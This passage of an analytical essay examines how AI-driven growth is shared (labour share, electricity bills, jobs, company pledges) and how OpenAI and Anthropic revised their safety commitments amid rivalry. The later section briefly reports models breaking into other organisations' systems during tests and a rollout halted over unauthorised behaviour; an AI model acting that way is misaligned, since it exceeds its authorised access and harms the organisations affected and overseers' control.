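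These figures are a real example of the arithmetic at the start. Productivity had to grow by about 1.3% a year to offset a fall from 60% to 43%, and it grew by 2.1%. Slower growth can't be the whole explanation for stagnant pay, because productivity was still growing at more than three-quarters of the earlier rate. The way the gains were divided changed more. The richest 1% of taxpayers received 80% of the increase in income reported on federal tax returns between 1980 and 2005.

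The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck argues in *Buying Time* (2014) that after postwar growth faded, rich democracies used a series of substitutes for it to postpone the dispute over shares. In the 1970s they relied on inflation. Suppose an economy produces 100, but workers demand 65 and owners demand 45. If prices rise by 10%, both groups can get the money they asked for, but it buys only what 59 and 41 would have bought before. Each group finds out afterwards that it got less than it wanted, and nobody has to refuse either one openly.

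Central banks ended the inflation around 1980 by raising interest rates, which also put many people out of work. Governments then borrowed to pay for benefits that taxes didn't cover, leaving later taxpayers to repay the debt. When governments tried to reduce their deficits in the 1990s, households borrowed instead, using mortgages and credit cards to buy what their wages couldn't. That ended with the financial crisis of 2008, after which governments and central banks had to rescue the lenders.

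Streeck's account fits the United States better than some other countries, and governments also borrow for reasons unrelated to disputes over shares, such as recessions and wars. But his account explains why slower growth needn't lead to open conflict at once. He argues that the delay lasted more than thirty years, and that each substitute for growth left behind a debt or a crisis that made the next round harder.

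### Growth without peace

Other evidence suggests that growth can also provoke disputes. In *Industrial Conflict and Business Fluctuations* (1952), the economist Albert Rees found that American strikes became more common as business improved and less common as it worsened. John Kennan's 1986 survey, *The Economics of Strikes*, reports the same pattern in later research, although strikes in good times tend to be shorter.

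Workers have more bargaining power during an expansion because employers with full order books lose more from each day of a strike, and strikers can more easily find other work. GM's expansion was one reason it was willing to pay for five years of labour peace. AI developers with long computing contracts also need to expand without interruption, which gives some leverage to anyone who can delay a data centre.

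The evidence on strikes counts against the idea that people stop arguing over shares whenever there is more to share, but it contradicts Wallich and Friedman less directly than it may seem to. Strikes rise and fall with the business cycle, while Friedman was writing about changes over a generation. A worker who strikes for a bigger raise may also be content with the system that pays it.

Britain's industrial revolution fits Wallich's argument less well. Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the century. Growth in output per worker was fast by earlier standards, but at about 0.8% a year it was too slow to make up for workers' falling share of output.

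Hope did not keep the peace either. Growth failed to postpone the dispute, and Parliament suppressed it. In the 1810s, textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines they blamed for their poverty, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Trade unions were illegal until 1824, and most working men couldn't vote until decades later.

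### Whether a dispute is settled, postponed or suppressed

A dispute over shares is settled if both sides still accept the division when growth slows. By this test, the Treaty of Detroit, GM's 1950 contract with its workers' union, only postponed the dispute. In 1970, GM's workers went on strike for two months. According to America, a Catholic magazine, the three main issues were wages, the cost-of-living formula and pensions, all of which the 1950 contract had covered. The workers won most of what they wanted, including a first-year raise of 51 cents an hour for someone earning $4. By the 1980s, unions had lost much of the strength that had won such contracts.

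Even so, the bargain held as long as it did because each side could hurt the other. GM could afford to pay, and the union could stop production. The terms were also easy to check, since anyone could look up the price index and work out the raise GM owed.

Some countries settled part of the dispute over shares before growth began. *How the Rich Can Help the Poor* (Lekachman, 1977) reports the economist Hollis Chenery's conclusion that only six developing countries could plausibly claim to have combined growth with greater equality. Two of them were Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments had broken up large estates and sold the land to tenant farmers around 1950. Farmers who owned their land received a share of later growth without having to bargain for it. But both governments also suppressed disputes over wages by restricting unions and strikes.

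Governments suppress a dispute when the losing side has neither votes nor the power to strike, or when the government can take these away. Lekachman names Brazil and Chile as countries whose elites readily chose repression over redistribution. Growth makes repression easier in one respect, because it pays for the police and the army and keeps the better-off loyal.

In Brazil, the army seized power in 1964, three years after the survey that had found much hope in Rio's favelas. The economy boomed from the late 1960s until the oil crisis of 1973, while the government censored the press and imprisoned and tortured its opponents. Quiet in the favelas during those years could have meant that people were still waiting their turn or that they were afraid to complain.

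## Who has gained and who has paid as AI has grown

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). This growth did not prevent disputes over how its gains were shared. Americans were already arguing about what AI was doing to their jobs and electricity bills, and candidates in November's elections campaigned on both.

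### Output, pay and AI's part in them

Most people's pay was growing more slowly than output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, while hourly pay and benefits rose by 1.0% after inflation. In the second quarter, real pay fell at an annual rate of 1.9%. Labour's share, the part of business output workers receive as pay and benefits, was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. By another measure, covering the whole economy, workers received 49.6% of national income. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since 1929.

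AI can explain only a little of this decline. Labour's share was about 65% just after the Second World War and has been falling for fifty years, according to Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026). In *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, the Reuters columnist McGeever blames the decline on workers' weaker bargaining power, technology and globalisation. He expects AI to make it worse, because companies and shareholders are likely to keep most of the savings.

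AI accounts for more of the growth in output, but estimates vary widely, partly because some subtract imports and others don't. If a company buys $100 million of computers and $70 million of them come from abroad, investment rises by $100 million but gross domestic product (GDP) rises by only $30 million. After subtracting imports, Federal Reserve Board economists estimated that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, or about a third of the total, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, put technology investment at half of all growth in the year to the second quarter, without subtracting imports. For 2025, Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution close to zero, according to Gizmodo.

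The growth figure is uncertain. The government first estimated 3.4% for the third quarter, then revised it to 4.3%. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes much of the increase to new figures for software prices.

All this measures spending on building AI. The benefits of using it should appear in productivity, but the evidence there is weaker. Most private economists estimate that AI adds 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to the bank BMO. Anthropic, which has an interest in a high figure, estimates 1.0 to 1.2 points. The Kansas City Fed (2026) found that industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth, but that this explained little of the overall improvement.

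Some economists doubt that new technology caused the improvement in productivity at all. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output grew at about the same rate as in 2013–2019, while growth in labour slowed by 1.3 percentage points a year. Productivity may therefore have risen because companies added fewer workers. It has grown by 2.2% a year since 2019, the same as the average since 1947.

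The clearest winners so far are people who own shares in the companies building AI or work for them. Since about 2000, the S&P 500 index of large American companies has risen about 600%, while workers' earnings have risen 12.5% after inflation. AI caused only the latest part of that gap, which people already resented.

### Electricity bills

Data centres can push other customers' electricity bills up or down. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 billion. If the utility has capacity to spare, the price can fall to 8.3 cents, because the same costs are spread over more kilowatt-hours. If serving the data centre costs an extra $400 million a year, the price rises to 11.7 cents. Existing customers gain only if the extra cost is below $200 million a year.

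Growing demand for electricity can lower or raise what customers pay. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that it had tended to lower average prices in American states up to 2024. But PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to pay power stations for being available, and its independent monitor calculated that data centres, including some not yet built, added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for the year from June 2025. This was nearly two-thirds of the total, and about $140 for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it.

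These findings are compatible if the grid had spare capacity in the earlier period and was running out of it by the later one. The auction also shows why it is hard to make data centres cover all the costs they create. A company can pay for the power lines to its site, but its demand also raises the auction price for households hundreds of miles away.

### Jobs

Layoffs were low in autumn 2026, and new claims for unemployment benefits were at a 57-year low, but hiring was weak. Employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%*, which summarises a report by Fortune. AI is one possible reason for the weak hiring. Another is the government's stricter immigration policy, as the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by more than a million since January 2025.

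The strongest evidence that AI has reduced employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from a large payroll company to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in this way.

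By contrast, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), the Federal Reserve note behind the GDP estimate, found only limited signs of a broad change in output and jobs. Both results can be right. If young people in exposed occupations were 2% of all workers, a 13% fall in their employment would lower total employment by less than 0.3%.

Even much larger losses could be hard to see in national figures. Goldman Sachs analysts suggested that AI could displace 6 to 7% of jobs while businesses adopt it. That would be about 10 million American jobs, or a million a year if adoption took a decade. Employers already lay off or dismiss about 1.6 million people a month, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). People who lose their jobs to AI may know it long before economists can prove it, so the political dispute can start well before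 then.

### How the disputes reached politics

Opposition to data centres began locally. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author invests in AI, describes residents of small rural towns objecting to new buildings at zoning hearings. Many union electricians and construction workers support the projects, though they know the work will last only two or three years. After that, few of the jobs remain, but the town still has the building and its effects on the grid.

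In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while one in ten was more excited than concerned.

By the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties were campaigning on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

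Companies spent money on both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules on AI, raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Transformer concluded that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety ones did well. Those results don't show how many votes the money changed, because campaign groups often back candidates who would have won anyway.

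In November 2025, President Trump brought growth into these disputes, writing that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "hottest" in the world and that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine". American officials made much the same argument after the Second World War. General Motors' workers then had a contract that guaranteed them annual raises, but nobody has offered most people a comparable guarantee for AI.

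People may also be losing patience because AI companies themselves predict mass job losses. Drivers stuck in Hirschman's tunnel would be unlikely to wait calmly if those in the moving lane kept warning them that the stuck lane might close.

### What companies offer in return

AI companies and their leaders have proposed many ways to share the gains, but most are pledges or requests for the government to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI could leave the economy stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality. He suggests paying employers to keep staff and insuring workers against having to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, which the government could fund by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone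 investments and a direct share of profits.

| Offer | Who would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Free chatbots | Developers, partly through advertising | Already available |
| Covering increases in electricity prices | Anthropic | Pledge |
| Giving away 80% of personal wealth | Anthropic's founders | Pledge |
| $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks | OpenAI's charitable foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company | Commitment made in October 2025 |
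| Income support or capital accounts | Taxpayers, including AI companies | Proposal that needs new laws |
| $1.5 billion for authors | Anthropic | Court settlement |

Free access to AI is the most valuable thing most people have received from its growth, and it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. But it goes to people who use AI, who may not be the people whose bills rose or who lost their jobs. Anthropic's settlement with authors compensates them for a specific harm, and the company agreed to it because they had sued. The founders' gifts could be very large now that Anthropic has listed its shares, but the founders will decide who benefits.

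A tax on AI companies would not yet raise enough to restore workers' share of American national income. One percent of that income is more than $300 billion a year. At the latest count, Anthropic and OpenAI together were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $118 billion a year, so even a tax that took all of it would restore less than half a percentage point. Amodei's plan for income support depends on AI making the economy much larger and on Congress taxing that growth.

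### How a supplier that cared would set its prices

A company could also share the gains through its prices. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, model an AI supplier that cares about society as well as profit. Pascual Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Their starting point is the standard rule for the most profitable price, to which they add one term:

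(P − MC)/P = M/ε.

P is the price and MC is the cost of supplying one more unit. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. M is 1 for a supplier that wants only profit. If ε is 3 and each unit costs $10 to supply, that supplier charges $15.

Caring about society changes M in three ways. A supplier that wants more people to benefit from AI lowers M, because a high price keeps some of them from using it. Concern about inequality raises M if the AI competes with poor workers and lowers it if the AI competes with rich ones. A supplier that wants to avoid disrupting people's working lives always raises M, though its motive may be selfish, such as avoiding public anger.

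A high AI price protects workers because the AI in the model does exactly the same work as they do, so they can't charge more than its price. Suppose an hour of someone's work used to cost $20 and AI can do it for $10. The next table gives the AI's price when it first goes on sale, which is also the worker's new wage. The top row comes from Lehr and Restrepo's results for low-paid occupations, and the bottom row applies their formula for competing suppliers to the same case.

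| Number of suppliers | Care only about profit | Also want wide access | Also want to protect low-paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $13.20 | $11.50 | $13.30 |
| Five | $10.60 | $10.30 | $11.20 |

A single supplier that wants wide access charges $1.70 less than one that doesn't. With five suppliers, the same goal lowers the price by only 30 cents, because competition has already brought it close to cost. The main thing socially minded competitors can still do is keep the price up to protect workers.

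They can do this only if they all want to. If just one of the five cared about workers and held back its own sales, the others would make most of those sales instead. By the same formula, that supplier would give up nearly all its business, and the price would rise only from $10.60 to about $10.75. A supplier willing to sacrifice profit for workers therefore can't do much for them by itself, just as one careful developer can't do much to slow a race.

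Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a supplier with little competition should keep its prices low, except perhaps at first, and they argue against heavy taxes on AI. A monopolist already sells too little, which protects workers at customers' expense, and a tax would reduce sales further. In their calculations, a government that cared equally about welfare and stability would at first tax AI by about 7% in the lowest-paid occupations and less than 1% in the highest-paid, and eventually not tax it at all. Their case is weaker if cheap open-weight models keep prices near cost, and they accept that protecting workers matters more when suppliers compete.

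Concern about inequality hardly affects their prices because low-paid workers often live in households that aren't poor. The average American cashier's household is near the middle of the income distribution, and many of the poorest households earn no wages. But the model counts only one occupation at a time, so it can't show what would happen if AI lowered pay in most occupations at once. It also excludes catastrophic risks, which would spread along with the benefits if a dangerous AI model were made cheap.

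### Perception or ownership

People who agree about these figures can still disagree about what the conflict is. One view is that it is largely about perception. Interconnected compares AI with free trade, which benefited many people a little while a few lost their factories and towns. People who have lost jobs will speak up at public meetings, while customers who save an hour a week with AI rarely will. Amodei similarly regards hostility to data centres as mainly an outlet for wider economic anxiety. Neither thinks that better publicity would be enough. Interconnected complains that nobody has put enough money into helping people adjust, and that telling laid-off programmers to pour concrete doesn't solve the problem.

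The other view is that the conflict is about ownership. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* gives the example of an AI assistant for doctors, which could give each doctor more time with patients or let a practice's managers give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. The technology is the same in both cases, and the result depends on who decides and what they gain. The essay calls for companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, for higher taxes on their profits and for strict enforcement of competition law. It also cites Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built without a profit motive.

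The ownership view better explains the income figures, since labour's share was falling long before people had formed any impression of AI. The perception view better explains why data centres attract so much anger, even where they may have lowered bills. Companies could test what drives the opposition by paying the whole increase in electricity prices where they build. If the opposition then faded, the dispute was about costs, but if it continued, residents probably objected to having no say.

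### What unequal gains mean for safety

Disputes over money can lead to safety rules. Someone angry about an electricity bill may vote for the same candidate as someone who fears that AI will escape control. A ban on new data centres would also slow the training of dangerous models, whether or not its supporters had that in mind. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely after the midterms, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

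But companies can settle the dispute over money without making anything safer. Suppose that compensating 5 million households with $10 a month would cost a developer $600 million a year, while testing a new model for three more months would cost it $1.2 billion in lost sales. The developer would rather compensate the households, even if bill payers and safety campaigners had formed a coalition. If the households then lost interest, the campaigners would have fewer allies. Lobbying may be cheaper still, since $125 million was enough to build one of the largest campaign groups in the industry.

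Measures that share the gains from AI can also make the race between developers safer or more dangerous. Breaking up a dominant company might lower prices, but in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, splitting the same resources among more firms makes catastrophe more likely. A tax on profits could make the race safer by reducing what the winner gains.

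## What AI companies did with their safety promises as rivalry grew

Anthropic published rules in September 2023 for how cautious it would be while competing with other AI companies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Each company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and promises to put certain safeguards in place before it trains or sells such a model. The companies wrote these promises themselves and can rewrite them, so the successive versions show what each was willing to promise as its rivals caught up.

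### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI issued the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers AI that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems or speed up AI research itself. It deals only with severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that significantly increases the risk of such harm. If a model creates an entirely new kind of threat, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

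The new version also contained an exception. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has released a system this dangerous without comparable safeguards, it can "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The argument for loosening safeguards after a rival does is that they prevent little harm if attackers can get the same help from the rival. Suppose a rival's unguarded model creates a 5% chance of a major attack each year. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards too, the chance might rise only to 5.5%, because most attackers would already have the help they needed. But if four more developers then did the same, the chance would reach 7.5%, although no developer after the first had raised it by more than half a percentage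 point.

Having stronger safeguards than the rival is also a weak requirement. On a scale from 0 to 100, a company at 90 could drop to 41 after a rival released a model at 40. OpenAI would never become the least careful developer, but the least careful developer would determine how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards. This resembles Polborn's model of dangerous technologies, in which nobody gains by being more careful than the most careless player. Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the exception when it appeared.

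Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even without the exception. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers how much risk other companies' models already create. The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

Google DeepMind and Meta had taken rivals into account in their safety rules two months earlier. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta reserved its strictest category for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a danger that other companies' models already posed would count for less.

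### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's original promise applied regardless of what its rivals did. PC Gamer quotes the 2023 wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models if our AI scaling outstrips our ability" to carry out the necessary safety procedures.

Anthropic loosened some details over the next two years. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to design the tests for each level of danger before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first used its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it removed the requirement that they stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a practical reason for each change and didn't mention competitors. For example, it said that testing every three months had forced staff to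 choose frequent tests over thorough ones. It also added new thresholds in the same period, so not every change loosened the policy.

Anthropic made a large change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger precautions are in the industry list, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

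Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

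Anthropic gave other reasons in its longer explanation. It had hoped that a model reaching a danger level would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it found it hard to tell when a model had reached one. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Some of the safeguards it had promised for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

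In Gan's model, when one of three developers slows down alone, the probability of catastrophe falls, though only from 75% to 57%. Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe depends on the further assumption that a developer that falls behind can no longer do the safety research others would have used. That may be true if researchers have to study the newest models to learn how to control them. It is less convincing for a short pause, after which the company would still have its staff and money.

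Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, all involving "highly capable" models, by which it means roughly AI that could double the speed of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
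| A rival has a better precaution that Anthropic could copy just as cheaply | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Rivals are close and one of them is careless | No promise to delay |

The bottom row follows from what the policy leaves out. Anthropic no longer promises to hold back in the situation in that row, where, according to the growth claim, companies' interests diverge from the public's.

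Anthropic took on new duties in exchange. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and let outside experts review the report once its models are powerful enough. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Disclosure helps the public only if somebody acts on it, whereas a pause would have worked without anyone else's help. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May, according to its list of versions.

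### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic already had the first models of a new class, called Mythos, in the month it dropped its promise to pause, and they were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Until then, only selected partners working on cyber defence could use them. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* puts their number at about 50, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

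Amodei defended the company on X on 21 October, writing, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Anthropic did have a lead when it announced Mythos in April. The model solved 77.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 54.2% for Google's best model.

How much Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos from the public is harder to measure than the model's lead. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision too. Anthropic's chatbot had been unavailable for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days, and the company had just stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside agent software. If Anthropic couldn't have served the public anyway, it gave up less by withholding the model. Big Technology also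 asks whether "most dangerous" had become a new way to advertise a model as the most powerful.

Releasing to defenders first may also have been good business. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, this kind of staged release was the developer's own best choice in most simulations. Anthropic's revenue rose from roughly $5 billion in the first quarter to nearly $12 billion in the second, while Mythos was not generally available. Nobody knows how much more it would have earned from a general release, but a company growing that fast could afford to wait.

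The restriction on Mythos gave the public some time. Defenders had the better tool for several months before October, when Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched it at exploiting flaws. But an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

Amodei listed nine decisions of this kind. For instance, he said Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals cite the strictness in their sales pitches. He chose the examples himself while answering Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill.

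### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He named commercial incentives as one cause of a race to the bottom. The heads of OpenAI and xAI also spoke in favour of slower development that month.

Recent events had given AI companies reasons for concern unrelated to sales. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed between 21 July and 5 August that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and that Google made a similar disclosure on 18 September.

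Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI development, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the first, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz praises both companies but says that neither gives evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

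Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's good practices. He says this happens partly through recruiting: when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in it. OpenAI's 2025 rules support his claim that companies copy one another, because they credit Anthropic's policy as the model for two kinds of safety report. But companies can also copy exceptions. By February 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had rules that made some of their precautions depend on what other companies did.

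Releases continued despite the slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his essay. On 28 September, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available less than eight weeks later.

### The statement against Anthropic

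On 18 November, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say the company "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for rules that suit it.

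More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The signatories include people who agree on little else about AI, such as Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster development.

The charge about pledges is mostly fair, since Anthropic had given up its promise to pause unilaterally. But it did so openly, with a long explanation, so "quietly" fits only the smaller changes of 2024 and 2025. The charge about lobbying refers to a real dispute over a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to stop a model, and it would have overridden some state safety rules. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would revise the part about state rules. By the end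 of November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement by name. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that in late November Amodei replied at length on X to a related accusation, that the company's plan amounts to handing power to AI. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that the race to the top is about setting an example, not beating less careful companies to the finish.

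The statement didn't stop the record share sale the next day. Investors may have thought customers wouldn't leave over such accusations. The signatories say that Anthropic's rivals are racing too but single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one. That is a reasonable complaint, but critics who punish only broken promises give companies a reason to promise less.

### The six-week delay

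Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented this and other measures as first steps towards the laws he wanted. The company would use the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits what people intend. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable.

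Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it. He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months, so the delay would use up roughly a tenth to a quarter of that.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime and the next model can start from better methods. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of fastest progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly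 all office work by about four. The forecasts have wide margins, and Lifland's group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because waiting hurts Anthropic by shrinking its lead over rivals but helps the public by delaying the point at which anyone builds something dangerous. A company that waits alone can lose half its lead and give the public only three more days. If every company waited, none would lose ground to the others, and the public would gain much more time. Lifland estimates that the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months.

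Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, closing at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't show that investors saw caution as good for business. A software developer notes in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, so careful investors already knew about it. Even if the delay had lowered the company's value by 2%, the much larger rise from other causes would have hidden the loss.

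The same critic mainly objects that outsiders can't check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic knew the original start date or will see the training begin. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough, and it also decides what counts as safety research, which the 14-day rule exempts. He still believes the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators inside the company could confirm the dates, but he notes that nobody has said they will. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

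The delay also affected no product on sale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the listing. The delay may have saved money in the short term, because computers that aren't training a model can serve customers, and Anthropic had just blamed a quarterly loss on the cost of computing. No public evidence shows that this influenced the decision.

Six weeks is also short given how much faster Anthropic now works. After a review inside the company, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast at well-specified tasks as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

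### Growth and rivalry when the companies decided

| Date | Decision | The company's growth | Its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to loosen safeguards if a rival is careless | Fast | Many had matched its original GPT-4 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Revenue about to more than double in a quarter | Several months behind its unreleased model |
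| February to June 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos | The same | Several months behind |
| September 2026 | OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra | Revenue about to level off for two months | Close |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining | 47% in the latest quarter, down from about 140% | OpenAI's newest model level with Anthropic's on one index |

These dates don't fit the claim that fast growth helps companies keep their safety promises. OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their written promises while growing extremely fast, and some of the restraint came after growth had slowed. But Anthropic was still growing fast, so its delay is weak evidence of how it would behave in a stagnant market. OpenAI's two flat months are the closest to a real stall, and they began after it had halted its launch.

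The half about competition fits better, because OpenAI and Anthropic both made their safety rules depend partly on what rivals do, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for this. But expected rivalry mattered more to Anthropic than the rivalry it already faced, since it was probably further ahead in February 2026 than at any time before or since, and it said that the danger it was preparing for hadn't arrived.

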